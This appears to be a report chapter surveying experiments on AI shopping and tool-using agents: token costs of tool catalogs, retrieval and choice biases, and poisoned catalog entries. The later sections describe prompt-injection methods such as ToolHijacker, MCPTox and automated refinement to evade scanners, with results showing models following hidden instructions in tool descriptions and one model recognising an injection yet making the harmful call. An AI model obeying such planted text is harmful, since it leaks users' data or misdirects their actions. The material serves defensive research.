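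According to the playbook, an agent that watches for a price drop notifies the consumer, who "currently" has to return and complete the purchase. Mastercard also notes that a federal court ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in March 2026 that a user's consent doesn't give an agent the platform's authorisation, so the consumer's permission doesn't guarantee the agent access to a shop.

AAIF also cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification during payment and worked no matter which model ran the agent.

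## Experiments on whether agents find and choose well

Spending limits and signed mandates restrict what an agent may buy, but it still has to find suppliers and choose among them. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in simulations with truthful catalog entries and no real money.

### The cost of listing a thousand tools

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives figures for how much of a model's context window tool descriptions take up. Five MCP servers, for services such as GitHub and Slack, offer 58 tools between them, and the definitions take up about 55,000 tokens. That is roughly 950 tokens per tool, so a thousand similar tools would need:

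1,000 × 950 = 950,000 tokens

This list would fill the 200,000-token context window in Anthropic's illustration almost five times. A million-token window could hold the list but would have little room left for the task. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading the list once would cost $4.75, while the forecast the agent is looking for costs a tenth of a cent from Acme. The estimate is rough because tools vary a lot in length. In Anthropic's sample, the average Slack tool takes up about 1,900 tokens and the average tool for Grafana, a monitoring product, about 600.

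Registry entries are much shorter. A thousand MCP Registry descriptions, each at the limit of 100 characters, would need only about 25,000 tokens if a token averages four characters. But the agent would still have to load the tool definitions from any server it picked.

The alternative is to search first and load afterwards. Anthropic's version works inside a single application:

1. The developer supplies all the tool definitions and marks most of them for later loading.
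2. The model starts with a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and perhaps three to five tools that it uses constantly.
3. When the model needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions of the remaining tools, for example for "github".
4. The search returns a few matches, and the software adds their full definitions to the context, at a cost of about 3,000 tokens.

In Anthropic's example with just over 50 tools, this reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The agent can still find only tools that the developer put in the collection. But the feature does test whether a model can describe what it needs and recognise a suitable result, which an agent also has to do when it searches a public registry.

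### Failures to retrieve, choose and use

A search may not return the right entry, the model may not choose that entry when it is returned, or the model may choose the right tool but call it incorrectly. A single success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

Anthropic reports that in internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that newer models handle long tool lists better, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or break down the remaining errors by cause, but it says the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and supplying the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

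Another of Anthropic's internal tests measured only how well a model uses a tool. Adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. A schema can require a date without showing whether the service expects "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06", and a model that guesses wrong will fail even if it has chosen the right tool.

In *Graph-of-Skills*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval separately from task success. They studied folders of skills, not MCP servers, and compared three ways of giving an agent access to the skills. The first let the agent open the whole library. The second returned up to eight skills whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the task. The third, their own method, also returned up to eight skills but considered which ones depend on others.

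The experiment used SkillsBench, a set of 87 technical tasks in fields such as finance and seismology, with a library of 1,000 skills. The table gives the average score out of 100 over two runs.

| Model | Whole library | Search by meaning | Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |

Ordinary search did worse than no search with all three models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing prerequisites. For example, a weather service might accept only map coordinates, so the concert organiser's agent would also need a tool to convert the venue's address, but nothing in her question about rain would lead a search to that tool.

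Graph-of-Skills deals with this by linking skills in advance. If one skill produces a file that another can use, the software draws a link from the first to the second. A language model proposes further links. When a task arrives, the software scores each skill by how well its text matches the request, then repeatedly passes part of each score along the links:

new score = α × direct match + (1 − α) × score received from linked skills

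Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the direct match counts. The software passes scores backwards along the links as well as forwards, so a skill that fits the request raises the scores of the skills that prepare its inputs. The backward direction matters most. With GPT-5.2 Codex, removing the backward links lowered the average score from 34.4 to 25.3, while removing the whole graph lowered it only to 29.3. If the software follows links only forwards, it fills the eight places with skills that use the matching skill's result, but the agent needs the skills that come before the matching one.

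Liu and colleagues then tested retrieval on its own, with a library of 200 skills. They checked the search results against SkillsBench's list of suitable skills for each task. Their method found 57.5% of the suitable skills in the library, compared with 54.2% for a similar search without the graph. It returned the complete set for 42% of tasks, compared with 37%. For most tasks, then, even the better method missed at least one suitable skill before the agent had made any decision.

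Deleting half of the descriptions reduced the share of suitable skills found by 14.6 percentage points, whereas deleting half of the formal input and output fields reduced it by 2.4 points. Good retrieval therefore relies heavily on free text, and publishers supply that text in a public catalog.

In a task that required counting pedestrians in a video, agents with the whole library eventually opened the same family of skills that Graph-of-Skills retrieved. They scored 0.267 out of 1, while agents using Graph-of-Skills scored 0.417, so access to the right skills was not enough for either group to score high. In a task about earthquake data, the agent with the whole library assembled all the skills it needed and passed, while Graph-of-Skills retrieved only some of them and the agent using it failed.

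Search saves more tokens as the library grows. With access to the whole library, GPT-5.2 Codex used 1.85 million tokens per task at 200 skills and 5.84 million at 2,000, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 million with Graph-of-Skills. At 200 skills, it scored slightly higher with the whole library (32.5) than with Graph-of-Skills (32.1). In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, search by meaning beat access to the whole library with all three models, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 89.3% to 93.6%. The chores have fewer hidden prerequisites than the technical tasks, which may explain why search by meaning did better there.

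### Choosing from a page of products

Tool tests have correct answers, but a shopper could reasonably choose any of several products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) therefore randomly changed listing details and measured how each change affected an agent's choice. Their mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four, with details copied from real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person.

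The first tests used choices with one right answer. When the request specified a budget, a brand or a colour, the newest models almost always complied. Among them, only Claude Sonnet 4 made errors, picking the wrong colour in 3.8% of trials. The models did worse when the request didn't say what to look for. In one test, the eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. In some failures, the model explained its choice as if the products were identical. In others, it acknowledged the better listing but still chose another, sometimes because it favoured the "standard" price or rating.

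For the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page in each category. They shuffled the products, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a badge. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying consumer choice. It assigns each product a utility U, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and other features. The probability that the agent picks product j out of eight is:

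P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

If Gemini 2.5 Flash picks a product 10% of the time and the shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge, the badge adds 1.897 to the product's utility. This multiplies the product's term in the formula by exp(1.897), or about 6.67, so its share rises to (0.1 × 6.67) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 6.67), or about 43%. The table gives the results for three changes to a product that starts at 10%.

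| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so "Overall Pick" contained no information about quality in this experiment. It might on a real site, so an agent that trusts it there isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the result shows that whoever awards the badge has a lot of power over sales, and a registry operator that marks some entries as recommended might have similar power.

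Position also affected the models' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ranked JSON list, like the ones registries return, instead of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A strong preference for "Overall Pick" also remained. The biases therefore don't come from how a model reads a screenshot, and they could affect agents that search catalogs directly.

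The researchers also tested what sellers could gain by rewriting their listings. A second language model, instructed not to invent features, saw the page and the products' market shares and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent. One rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewrite had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and shopping model, but it raised the share by 9 to 24 points in the rest. A seller that can test several versions could keep the one that works, although competitors can do the same, and the experiment changed only one listing at a time.

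ACES tests only the choice itself. The agent can't open a product page, look in another shop or ask the buyer a question. It also has to choose something, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would sensibly decline to buy. Nobody receives a product, so we can't tell from a higher market share whether the rewritten description led to a better or worse purchase.

### Repetitions with other models

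Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, have since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview with ACES. Their poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, describes the same general pattern: position effects that differ by model, a penalty for sponsored listings, a large benefit from the platform's endorsement, and gains from rewritten descriptions. The details can change with any model update. In the original study, replacing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller that adapts its listing to one version may therefore lose the advantage as soon as the model is updated.

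*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports over 80,000 shopping experiments that MIT Media Lab researchers ran on 17 models and compared with a human baseline. It found that order, ratings, prices and short persuasive messages influenced the models strongly and systematically, while people were far less sensitive to all of these. The models also treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

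*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by agents using five models with field data on human shoppers. The results were more favourable on one point, since agents looked at more products than people did and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. Agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. These results are compatible with the MIT experiments, because order may still influence an agent's final choice after it has inspected many products.

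*A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit published in October 2026, measured how large a price difference would offset the advantage of being listed first. When prices were equal, every model overwhelmingly chose the first listing. For models whose choices depended on price, a difference of at most 3.2% offset that advantage. The figure was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models whose choices depended little on price.

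The audit measured position with no other cues, whereas the ACES products also differed in brand, rating and reviews. This may explain why the 3.2% figure seems hard to reconcile with the doubling of price in ACES. A separate ACES test resembles the audit more closely. When eight listings were identical except for a 1% discount on one, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the discount in only 0.5% of trials, wherever it appeared. Position seems to matter most when a comparison is difficult or when the agent has nothing else to decide by. If so, it could have a large effect in a registry of free tools, where an agent may see several similar descriptions and no prices.

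### A market in which the sellers reply

Listings in ACES are fixed, but many agents will deal with sellers that have agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates such a market. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and a language model acts for each customer and business. A customer's agent searches a catalog of names and descriptions, asks businesses about prices and facilities, receives proposals and pays for one.

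Each customer wants certain items and one or two facilities, such as parking. Bansal and colleagues score a purchase by its utility to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the concert organiser's agent has to order a crew dinner, which costs $100 on average, from a restaurant with parking. If the agent pays $90 and the restaurant has parking, the utility is $200 − $90 = $110. If the restaurant has no parking, the utility is −$90. An agent that buys the cheapest meal without asking about parking can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

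The experiment separates search from choice by comparing two conditions. In one, the agent writes its own queries and gets pages of ten results, matched by words. In the other, it receives the three best-matching businesses and only has to question them and decide. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when they were given the best matches, and did worse when they had to search. Most of their loss came from finding businesses rather than dealing with them. Qwen3-14b, an open model, did badly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought repeatedly without clear criteria, and better search couldn't fix either problem.

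When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may be able to do better. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't do better. Agents can make a worse purchase from a larger catalog even when it contains a better supplier, which is a reason for registries to return short lists and for agents to filter them carefully.

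Agents' preference for the first proposal they received probably contributed to these losses. Across the models, agents accepted the first of three proposals 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the advantage was smaller in some cases. When choosing contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first acceptable offer can be reasonable if waiting has serious drawbacks or the offers are equally good. But it makes agents miss better offers that arrive later, and a business can exploit the habit by replying faster instead of improving its service.

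The order of search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever they appeared in the list. In ACES, GPT-4.1 had strongly preferred the first position. One possible reason for the difference is that an ACES agent chooses directly from the list, while a Magentic agent first talks to the businesses and is then influenced more by the order of their replies.

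### Sellers that exaggerate or give orders

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. There were five kinds:

- false credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- a fake system instruction to always choose this business
- a stronger version with a fake emergency and claims that competitors were under investigation

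None of the manipulations had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, fake instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

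Resistance to these texts is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because the texts were conspicuous, with capital letters and emergency warnings, and the businesses didn't revise them after a failure. The rewritten descriptions in ACES contained no instructions and still shifted some choices by more than 20 points. A seller may gain more from plausible, well-targeted claims than from crude commands. The next section covers experiments with poisoned tool entries, which test more varied attacks.

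The simulation also leaves out the ways a market might correct itself. Businesses and agents don't learn from earlier purchases, and customers can't leave reviews or get refunds. A restaurant can lie about its parking to every customer without losing its reputation. But real sellers have money at stake and can refine their tactics over time, so real markets could work better or worse than the simulated one.

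### Shopping on the live web

ACES and Magentic Marketplace give the agent a prepared catalog. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tests models on consumer tasks with live web search, so a model has to find the options as well as compare them. In tests at the end of November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.4% on food tasks, 50.9% on gaming and 44.8% on do-it-yourself projects, but 28.1% on shopping. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worst on shopping, scoring 15.7% and 18.5%.

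These scores aren't directly comparable with those from ACES, where Gemini 2.5 Flash followed every instruction about budget, brand and colour. An ACES agent sees all eight products at once and is guaranteed that one meets the request. An agent looking for 200 rain ponchos on the open web has neither advantage.

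## Experiments on poisoned catalog entries

Catalog poisoning means publishing or altering entries so that agents pick a harmful or inferior resource or follow hidden instructions. In most of the experiments described so far, agents chose among honest entries. Bansal and colleagues' simulated market did include manipulative sellers, but they used only crude, fixed texts. Other researchers have built software that writes a poisoned entry, tries it on a model and rewrites it until it works.

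### Four aims of a poisoned entry

| Aim | What the attacker does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Get retrieved | Words the entry to match many likely requests | The entry takes one of the few places in the search results |
| Get chosen | Adds boasts, or a name the model favours | The agent prefers the entry to an equal or better one |
| Give instructions | Hides an instruction in a description | The agent does something its principal never asked for |
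| Change after approval | Publishes a harmless version and replaces it later | The agent relies on a check that no longer applies |

Suppose an attacker publishes a fake weather tool to target the concert organiser's agent. For the agent to use the tool, the tool's entry has to appear when the agent searches for a Seattle forecast, and the agent has to choose it over Acme's. But an attacker who only wants the organiser's files doesn't need the agent to call the tool, because an instruction in the tool's description can take effect as soon as the application loads the description.

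The MCP Registry's short entries leave little room for hidden instructions, and an agent receives the longer tool descriptions only after its application connects to the server. Most MCP experiments therefore start with the poisoned tool already connected. An Agent Card contains its full descriptions, so a poisoned card can influence an agent before the agent contacts the provider.

### Getting retrieved and getting chosen

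An attack on selection has to pass two stages. The search system must return the entry, and the model must then pick it over the others:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen given retrieved)

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker around these two stages. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as weather questions, but can't see the catalog, the search system, the agent's model or users' actual requests. The attacker therefore builds imitations of all four and develops the attack on them.

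ToolHijacker writes the description in two parts. For retrieval, a language model condenses a few made-up requests into a statement of what the tool does, so that its meaning is close to users' requests. For selection, one model proposes wordings while another acts as the agent and picks from five tools, and the software keeps the wordings that get the tool chosen most often. A variant of the attack uses the internal calculations of open models to improve both parts.

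Shi and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. They used one task, with GPT-4o as the agent and a search that returned five tools. They reported the retrieval and success rates, and the middle column is the success rate divided by the retrieval rate.

| Description | P(retrieved) | P(chosen given retrieved) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
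| Selection part only | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

For example, the selection part alone appeared in the search results in 65% of trials, and GPT-4o chose it in 97% of those, so the attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall. The retrieval part alone always appeared in the results, but GPT-4o usually chose another tool. A defender can therefore stop most attacks by making either retrieval or selection unlikely.

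The main experiment used 14 tasks, with 100 phrasings of each, and two collections of tools. The size of the larger collection offered little protection. A single malicious entry among 9,650 legitimate ones still reached the top five for 95.1% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 85.1%, or about 89% of the times it appeared. Across eight models from the Llama, Claude and GPT families, the attack's average success rate ranged from 70% to 100%.

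Cruder attacks did much worse. Shi and colleagues tried five kinds of handwritten text that ordered the model to pick the tool, and these succeeded against GPT-4o in 0.4% to 32.1% of trials. The orders had little to do with the task, so the search system often left those entries out of its results. An experiment that skips the search stage can therefore overestimate how well such attacks would work in a real catalog.

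### A seller who rewrites its own entry

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a legitimate supplier that wants more business. They gave six models five tools for the same job, such as weather forecasting or checking email addresses, so an equal share of the calls would be 20%. The supplier could change its tool's name and description but not its inputs. It could see its competitors' entries, a sample of requests and its own share of the calls.

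In each round of the attack, a language model rewrites the entry and the software measures the tool's share over 100 requests. The attack runs for ten rounds, but most of the gain comes in the first two. Sneh and colleagues compared the attack with a few stock sentences that can be added to any description and call the tool effective, popular and trusted by a well-known AI company.

| Model | Original entry | After ToolTweak | With the fixed boast |
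|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The boast beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, so a supplier could win business from them without special software. The ToolTweak figures also come from the best of the ten rounds, which slightly overstates the attack's effectiveness. Names also affected the models' choices. They chose two identical tools at very different rates when the tools' names differed only in a final 1 or 2.

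The model always saw all five tools, so these figures measure only the second factor in the formula. They are much larger than the gains Allouah and colleagues found from rewriting product listings, perhaps because Sneh and colleagues' agents had little besides the wording on which to base their choice.

Ordinary marketing can have the same effect. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Context7 and Exa, two MCP servers that supply up-to-date programming documentation. Exa's tool description praises the tool and strongly encourages models to use it for any coding task. Ye and colleagues report that a model may call Exa even when the user has asked for Context7. They classify this as "implicit" poisoning because the description exaggerates but contains no openly malicious instruction. A rule that forbids such text but still lets suppliers advertise would be hard to write.

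### Instructions in tool descriptions

A poisoned description can also make an agent misuse its other tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each test added one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones and gave the model a harmless request. The poisoned description included a harmful action, a condition for taking it and a plausible reason, such as a security check. The agent could carry out the action with a legitimate tool, without ever running the poisoned one.

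For example, the organiser's agent might have a fake weather tool and a genuine email tool. If the weather tool's description contains a false rule about where to send email, her message to the stage crew could go to a stranger. This kind of attack, which changes one input to a tool call the user wanted, had the highest average success rate, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, and in 26.7% when an unrelated request triggered them.

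Wang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and settings. On average, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses, and the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, complied in 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, though a user would probably still consider them unsafe.

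More capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-32B complied in 23.7% of cases with its reasoning mode off and in 58.5% with it on. Wang and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's more reliably.

They wrote these attacks with some help from language models but didn't refine them against a target. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this refinement for 548 of the MCPTox cases. One model writes the description, a second plays the agent, and a third tries to detect malicious text. The first model then revises the description using feedback from the other two. The attacks' success rate rose in all 12 settings they tested, and by more than ten percentage points in eight.

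The automated attacks were also harder to detect. In tests with o1-mini, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the original poisoned tools but only 1.0% of the new ones. A stronger detection method still flagged 31.4% of the new ones, compared with 77.4% of the originals.

The highest success rate in these tests, 84.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues report that the original MCPTox attacks already succeeded on that model in 48.2% of cases, but the MCPTox team measured 1.2% for the same type of attack in its basic form. For the other 11 settings, the two teams' baselines differ by less than 11 points. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo or handled its invalid responses differently.

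### Tests that ran the tools

MCPTox records the tool call that a model produces but doesn't run it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, presented in November, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools. They tested 18 models in 12 setups: 11 agent frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to its tools, and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They tried 45 attacks on each combination of model and setup, mostly through tool descriptions. They connected the agent to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They also planted a secret in the agent's working folder and set up a web server to record anything the agent sent to the simulated attacker.

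The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. That figure depends heavily on the definition of success:

- In 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total, the secret reached the recording server.
- In another 487 runs, or 5.3%, the agent contacted the recording server without delivering the secret.
- In the remaining 1,371 successes, or 14.9% of runs, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the recording server.

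Most of the calls in the last group went to tools on the malicious server, which logged them and sent nothing further. A real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever it received, so 2.8% isn't an upper limit on the damage. But 22.9% is far too high as a rate of data theft in this experiment.

The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded 23.4% to 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups, and none of the 12 checked descriptions for malicious text. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because its software rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack required.

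Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library should pass on tool information unchanged. The makers of AutoGen and Haystack treat MCP servers as trusted, and the maintainers of the MCP software development kit expect the application to review tool calls. All four leave the checking to others, as the MCP Registry does when it leaves moderation to sub-registries.

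### Whether newer models resist better

The same study gives the best available comparison of models, because every model faced the same attacks. The table shows 11 of the 18.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
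| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resist these attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model does worse than its predecessor, so newer models aren't always more resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause of these differences is how much each company invests in training its models to resist, although they couldn't rule out other explanations.

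The models with low scores handled the attacks differently. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. In four of its ten failures, it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. The provider's content filter also protected Claude Fable 5 by blocking a number of runs before the model could respond. The 0.4% figure excludes those runs.

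DeepSeek-R1 had the strangest results, complying in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, and the model may also have struggled to use the tools at all. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so a low score could reflect poor tool use as well as resistance to the attacks.

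The newest models also had an easier test in one respect. Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, and didn't revise them to defeat a particular model. Li and colleagues showed how much revision can help an attacker, but tested only older models. The ToolHijacker and ToolTweak experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier. We therefore have good evidence that some 2026 models refuse to follow familiar hidden instructions, but much less evidence about whether they resist a persuasive entry without hidden instructions.

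### Filtering and rewriting descriptions

Many defences look for text that reads like an order or seems unnatural. They did badly against ToolHijacker, whose entries read like ordinary tool descriptions. Shi and colleagues tested two models trained to ignore injected instructions, and the attack still succeeded in at least 87% of cases. A detector that checks whether hidden instructions distract a model missed every malicious entry. A filter for unnatural wording missed six of the seven entries that ToolHijacker's main version wrote for the smaller collection.

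Simple rules catch more of the direct attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 legitimate descriptions, six of them because they contained instructions on when the model should use a related tool. The 25 attacks it missed used methods such as writing in a different language, phrasing the instruction as a policy, or putting it somewhere other than the description.

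A catalog can also rewrite entries instead of rejecting them. Sneh and colleagues had a model restate every description in neutral language before the agent saw it. On Grok 3 Mini, this reduced the fixed boast's share from 89.4% to 22.7%, close to a fair 20%. Rewriting worked less well against ToolTweak, whose share on DeepSeek Chat fell from 81.6% to 48.6%, then rose to 59.7% when the attacker practised against the defence. The rewriting did not change the tools' names, and a neutral description can still contain false claims.

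TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues developed, ignores the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's code:

1. It finds the parts of the program that the tool actually uses.
2. It removes comments and shortens long names, where an attacker could hide misleading text.
3. A language model describes what the remaining code does.
4. The system runs test tasks and deletes any claim that fails.

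Ye and colleagues tested new descriptions for 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed 4.3% more tasks with them than with the originals, and each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to produce. The researchers also made inferior copies of tools to compete with the originals. With the new descriptions, agents chose copies with one important function disabled 18.8% of the time and copies that worked but lacked security checks 41.6% of the time.

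An attacker can respond by putting misleading names in the code itself. Over 15 rounds, the attack success rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%. Ye and colleagues consider the system resilient because the rate didn't keep rising, but an attack that works about half the time is still a serious weakness.

TRUSTDESC also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish. Even if the operator publishes it, the server may run different code. An accurate description of the code also may not show whether the results are good.

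### Pinned versions and signatures

None of these experiments gives a separate success rate for changing an entry after approval. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of their 12 setups compares a server's new tool descriptions with the old ones. They recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and schema at first contact and warning the user if it changes, but didn't test this.

Pinning would reliably detect a changed description, since any edit produces a different hash. It would also flag every legitimate correction, and a user who gets many alerts may start approving changes without reading them. Pinning can't help if the description was already poisoned when the user approved it, and it doesn't cover tool results, which can also contain instructions.

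A signature on an Agent Card doesn't help if the publisher wrote the poisoned text. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) therefore treat where a card came from and whether its text can be trusted as separate questions. They built a system called SECCARD to examine the text.

### Screening Agent Cards

SECCARD checks a card before an agent acts on it. It first confirms that the card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules to detect problems such as disguised characters, suspicious addresses and skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose. Finally, a language model classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can't make it take any action.

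Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish ten kinds of attack. Some are meant to get an agent selected, for example through inflated claims or instructions to the model reading the entry. Others misrepresent what the agent does, for example by listing skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The rest are meant to avoid detection, for example by hiding the attack in irrelevant text.

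A search for real cards at the standard address on 36.1 million domains found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled the cards, agreed on 96.8% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent and contained an instruction to recommend that agent first. The search probably missed cards in private registries or at other addresses, and the labels cover only what the cards claim, not how the agents behave.

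Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards. For the second, they took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten poisoned versions of each. The third had 260 attack cards written by a language model. The table shows the share of bad cards that five of the nine judges caught and, where the set included benign cards, the share of benign cards they wrongly flagged.

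| Judge | Real cards: caught / false alarms | Poisoned copies: caught / false alarms | Invented attacks: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% / 5.0% | 97.0% / 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% / 25.9% | 91.0% / 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 45.7% | 88.0% / 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% / 0.7% | 68.8% / 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% / 14.9% | 33.7% / 5.0% | 25.8% |

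GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate of 1.7% on the second set is one card out of 60. The real cards give a better idea of what an operator would face. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of them, 25 correctly and 14 that were benign. A person could easily review 39 cards, but an agent that automatically rejected every flagged card would lose some honest suppliers, or almost half of the honest suppliers if Claude Haiku 4.5 were the judge.

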